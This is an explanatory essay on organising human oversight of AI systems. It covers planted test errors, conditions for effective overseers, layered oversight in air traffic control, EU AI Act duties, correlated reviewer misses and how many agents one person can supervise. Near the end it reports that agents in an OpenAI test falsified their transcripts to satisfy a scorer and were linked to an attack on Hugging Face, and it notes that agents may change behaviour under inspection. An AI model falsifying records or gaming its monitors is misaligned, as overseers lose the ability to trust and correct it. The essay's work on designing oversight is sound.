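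Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will simply adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out learning. In the coding experiment, people found 28 per cent of the hidden errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Practice with the tasks may explain some of this improvement. In ordinary work, though, nobody tells reviewers about the errors they missed, so they have little chance to learn from them.

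Mitchell and colleagues list one remedy that would supply that feedback: a company can plant known errors in an agent's output and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. This also makes errors less rare, so reviewers have more reason to keep looking. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who learns to spot the fakes will catch them all but may still miss a real error, such as a wrong price.

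Planted errors could also test the main claim. Researchers could give the same reviewers a new set each month for a year, along with some tasks to do without AI, and compare them with colleagues who do the work themselves. If reviewers' scores fell at the end of a shift but recovered the next morning, breaks would be enough. If their scores and their unaided work both got worse over the year, they would need regular practice at the job itself.

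## Organising people to oversee AI systems

Planted errors and better displays help a reviewer only if her employer gives her the time to look and the authority to act on what she finds. Human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it, therefore depends on how an organisation divides and staffs the work.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

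| Condition | What it means | What an employer can provide | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does, or its effects | Authority to override, and a stop control that works | Operators at Fukushima lost the means to cool the reactors |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy | Displays of what the system is doing, and records of its past errors | The crew at Three Mile Island did not know the relief valve was open |
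| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention | Breaks and a manageable workload | Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | A role without conflicting goals | Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power |

Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also make sure that an AI tool treats applicants fairly. If she can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, her two duties conflict. An employer can avoid this by making someone else responsible for fairness.

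Records can affect an overseer's intentions for better or worse. If she has to file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may leave a wrong output alone because she doubts she could justify the change. An employer could also ask her to explain a random sample of her approvals, so that agreeing with the system is no longer the easier choice.

The conditions make a useful checklist, but "if and only if" is too strong. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and deliberately leave the word vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. As a result, whenever an overseer misses an error, someone can say her knowledge must have been insufficient. Flach raised the same objection to attributing accidents to a loss of situation awareness. An employer can avoid this circularity by setting a standard in advance, for example that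 overseers must find 80 per cent of planted errors and be able to halt the system within ten seconds.

### Three layers of oversight in air traffic control

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They separate the task an AI system helps with from the work of overseeing the system, and divide oversight into three layers. One of their examples is an air traffic control centre where AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast each aircraft's path, warn of collisions and recommend new routes.

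| Layer | Who does it | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Alerts and predicted paths, checked continuously against other instruments | Accept, change or override a recommendation, or switch off a faulty tool |
| Systemic | Engineers, AI developers and experienced controllers | Logs, incident reports and error trends, often weekly or monthly | Retrain or redesign the tool, or switch to a backup |
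| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Audits and incident reports, checked against the regulations | Demand evidence, require changes or suspend the system |

Suppose the tool recommends turning an aircraft left to avoid another, and the controller sees that the turn would take it into a storm. She overrides the recommendation to protect that aircraft, then reports the problem. Engineers find a dozen similar cases in the logs and trace them to the weight the model gives to weather data. They correct the weight to prevent the same mistake with later aircraft, and test the new version in simulation. Many organisations require several weeks of simulation without an incident before controllers can use the change. Meanwhile, a compliance officer can suspend the tool's route recommendations.

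The systemic layer is like mission control's back rooms, but much slower. It helps only if reports reach it and someone there acts on them. At OpenAI, what responders knew about the agents' message board did not reach the right leaders in time.

Gaube and colleagues write that real-time oversight might fail because responsibilities are unclear between controller and supervisor, or because controllers have a heavy workload. In January 2025, a controller in the Washington tower was overloaded, and the supervisor did not split the combined jobs. A completed template would have shown that the supervisor had the authority to split them, but not how heavy the workload should be before he did.

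The framework comes with a template for writing down such arrangements, which its developers also tried on hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring usefully showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But the developers filled in the examples themselves and have not tested whether organisations that use the template have fewer accidents.

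### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

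- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

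These articles cover the overseer's power and knowledge in some detail, but her attention and intentions much less. Suppose an employer gives one trained recruiter a stop button and 500 applications to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 58 seconds for each. A regulator could object that this is not effective oversight, but the Act does not specify how many errors the recruiter must catch or how much time she must have. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

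Employers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The AI Act originally applied them to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in products such as machinery, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

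It also softens a general duty on AI literacy. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now must only take measures to support their learning. Article 26 sets a separate, stricter standard for overseers.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act waives this rule in policing, border control, migration and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest.

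A second reviewer helps less than one might expect if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of false matches. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If p is the share each misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a false match is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent. Out of 100 false matches, the first reviewer lets 20 through. The second stops eight of those, compared with 16 if their errors were independent.

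Reviewers can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. Suppose a third of the false matches involve people who look very alike, and each reviewer misses 60 per cent of these and none of the others. Each then misses 20 per cent of all false matches. The two reviewers miss the same 36 per cent of the lookalikes, or 12 per cent of all false matches. The same resemblance will often fool a second person who compares the same two photographs. She would add more by checking something else, such as whether the matched person was in another city that day.

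Reviewers may also relax if they know someone else is checking. If each now misses 30 per cent of false matches and the correlation stays at 0.5, 19.5 per cent get past both, so the pair is hardly better than one careful reviewer. An employer can test for this by planting false matches and counting how many get past one person and how many get past both.

The rule also makes a true match more likely to be rejected, because one reviewer's doubt is enough. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true matches, independently, the pair rejects nearly 10 per cent. That is acceptable when the alternative is arresting the wrong person.

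### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots use a simple formula for how many one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot can safely work unattended, and interaction time is how long it then needs the person's attention. The same formula can be applied to AI agents:

number of agents = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 agents, because she has time to attend to ten others while each one works alone.

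This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents need her at evenly spaced times, that she switches between them instantly and that she never takes a break. If she needs an extra minute to remember what each agent was doing, the interaction time becomes 3 minutes and the number falls to seven. If the times vary at random with averages of 20 and 2 minutes (following exponential distributions), each of 11 agents waits more than 4 minutes on average before she gets to it. If a server fault stops all 11 at once, the last waits 20 minutes.

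Making an agent wait for its supervisor is harmless only if it stops working in the meantime. The formula also assumes that the supervisor knows how long she can safely look away. A stuck robot stops moving, but an AI agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working, and can delete the wrong files seconds after she turns to another agent.

The overloaded controller in the Washington tower had 12 aircraft, about the number of agents the formula allows one person to supervise. AI companies already run far more agents at once. About 1,200 took part in the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Supervising them would take 110 people at a time if each handled 11 agents, or 172 if each handled seven. The test does not show how OpenAI staffs its ordinary work, but no company is likely to put that many people on every large run.

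Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and suggest containing them with limits set in advance. For example, a company could deny agents access to the internet, so that nobody has to watch for attempts to use it. People can also review a sample of the work afterwards, but that is too late to prevent any harm it has already caused.

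### Oversight as a job

Even a well-chosen sample helps little if reviewers stop caring about the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

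Participants preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or focus on borderline cases. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may keep a reviewer interested, but the worst errors are probably not in the easiest tests. When the groups designed their own interfaces, they wanted to understand their role and the AI's decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues and the AI.

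*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course through a three-month term. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and write down how the assistant should have behaved. The assistant had 159 users and 2,493 interactions.

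If each interaction was one conversation, eight tutors each reviewing five different conversations a week for 12 weeks would cover 480, or about 19 per cent of the total. A random sample of that size would have an 88 per cent chance of catching a fault that appeared in ten conversations, but only a 19 per cent chance of catching one that appeared once. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a recurring fault, but it would probably miss a single dangerous answer.

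The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they worked. But they called the task tedious, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and they missed the contact with students that made the rest of their job worthwhile.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes:

- A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review.
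- They could save a conversation for later.
- A shared page let them discuss conversations with other tutors.
- They received comments on their own reviews.
- They could send messages to students.
- The researchers revised the assistant's instructions, using the tutors' comments so far.

Tutors liked the filter and the shared page most. The filter let them concentrate on more interesting conversations, and the shared page gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. However, all but one also rated the task as sociable as before or less so, perhaps because the new page made them notice what was still missing. The messages did little to bring tutors and students together because students could not reply to them.

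The changes did not solve the tutors' main problem, which was not knowing whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface cannot make up for this if nothing connects the overseer's comments to the system's behaviour. The lecturer had chosen to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the assistant changed only once. A course that updated its assistant every week could show tutors what their comments had achieved.

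The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that he had objected to opposite things in two conversations. Better screens could show such disagreements, but someone in charge of the course has to decide how much help the assistant should give. Otherwise, the standard depends on which tutor reviews the conversation.

Eight tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of term, when they were busy with their own courses. More importantly, the study measured how they felt about the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found. Bored reviewers probably miss more errors, but satisfied reviewers can miss them too. People who used Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display were more confident when they missed an error, so an employer should measure both satisfaction and accuracy.

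### Who takes the blame

A tutor who overlooks a bad explanation is unlikely to be punished for it, but overseers of more dangerous systems may be. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Like the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, the person nearest the system takes the damage, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples was the accident at Three Mile Island.

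In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The car's software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

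The NTSB found that Vasquez's inattention was the immediate cause of the crash and that Uber's poor safety management contributed to it. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a machine that mostly drove well for hours, with few measures to keep her attentive.

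In 2022, Ben Green, an American technology policy researcher, reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring it, he argued, therefore gives a false sense of security and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

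People do sometimes catch a machine's errors. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a US child-welfare hotline where a fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. But they also had other information about the family, whereas many overseers have only what the system shows them.

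Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks any of these is not morally responsible for the harm, so anyone tempted to blame her should first check what she could have known and done. Several people can be responsible at once, including managers who designed an impossible job. This is a fair moral test, but Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

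People seem to apply a similar test to themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with its crash than those who had one. This finding is about how overseers see their own responsibility, which an employer or a court may see differently.

Neither reply answers Green's demand for evidence, which is his best point. Before it adopts a system, an agency can meet that demand by planting errors and applying the review formula to see whether the system and its overseers together make fewer mistakes than the system alone. The AI Act could support such tests because it requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", but Gaube and colleagues point out that regulators will find it hard to turn that word into criteria for compliance.

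### How far the control-room comparison goes

Much of what is known about people in control rooms also applies to AI oversight. Reviewers get tired, ignore alarms that are usually false and trust a colleague's confident summary, whatever machine they are watching. An AI company can use the same remedies, such as giving one person clear authority to stop the system, deciding in advance when a job needs a second person, and keeping independent records. These remedies may not work as well for AI systems, which differ from power stations in several ways.

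The most obvious difference is speed. The relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, so a crew with the right information could have saved the core. An AI agent can send a confidential file to a stranger in less than a second. A person can set limits on such actions beforehand or repair the damage afterwards, but can't stop them midway unless the system waits for her.

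AI systems also change more often than most industrial plants do. A reactor operator can train for years on the same design, and air traffic controllers may spend weeks in simulation before they get new software. Developers may replace an AI model within months, and even an unchanged model can become less accurate as the world changes. An overseer who has learned one version's typical mistakes may look for them in the next version and miss new ones. After each update, overseers need examples of the new version's errors as well as a list of its new features.

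Ecological displays reveal reactor faults that nobody predicted because they are based on known physical laws, such as conservation of mass. There is no comparable law for what an AI model should write next, and its developers cannot yet fully explain how it arrives at an answer. An ecological display of a model's reasoning would therefore have no equivalent of a mass balance to show.

A company can check some of what an agent does using measurements made outside the agent. For example, it can compare the money the agent spends with the invoices, or the data leaving the agent's computer with the amount its task requires. If an agent reports that it sent a 2-megabyte summary but a separate network meter records 2 gigabytes, the overseer can tell that something is wrong without understanding the model. Such checks cover only what the company can measure externally, so they would catch a large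 leak but not bad medical advice.

An AI agent must not be able to alter the instruments and records used to monitor it. Unlike a faulty gauge, an agent may change its behaviour to pass an inspection. Some of the agents in the OpenAI test falsified their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Control-room staff have dealt with broken instruments and dishonest people, but seldom with a machine that tampers with its own record.

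In other respects, AI systems are easier to oversee. A company can usually pause a hiring system, though this causes some delay, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and an air traffic controller cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air while she decides what to do. Pausing an agent halfway through a bank transfer or a software update is riskier, which is why the AI Act calls for a stop that leaves the system in a safe state.

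Researchers can also recreate an AI system's work far more easily than they can simulate a nuclear accident. The Halden experiment on ecological displays used six crews, because licensed operators and full simulators are scarce. A company can save an AI agent's work, plant an error in it and show the same case to hundreds of reviewers, varying the display, the workload and the number of colleagues each reviewer works with.
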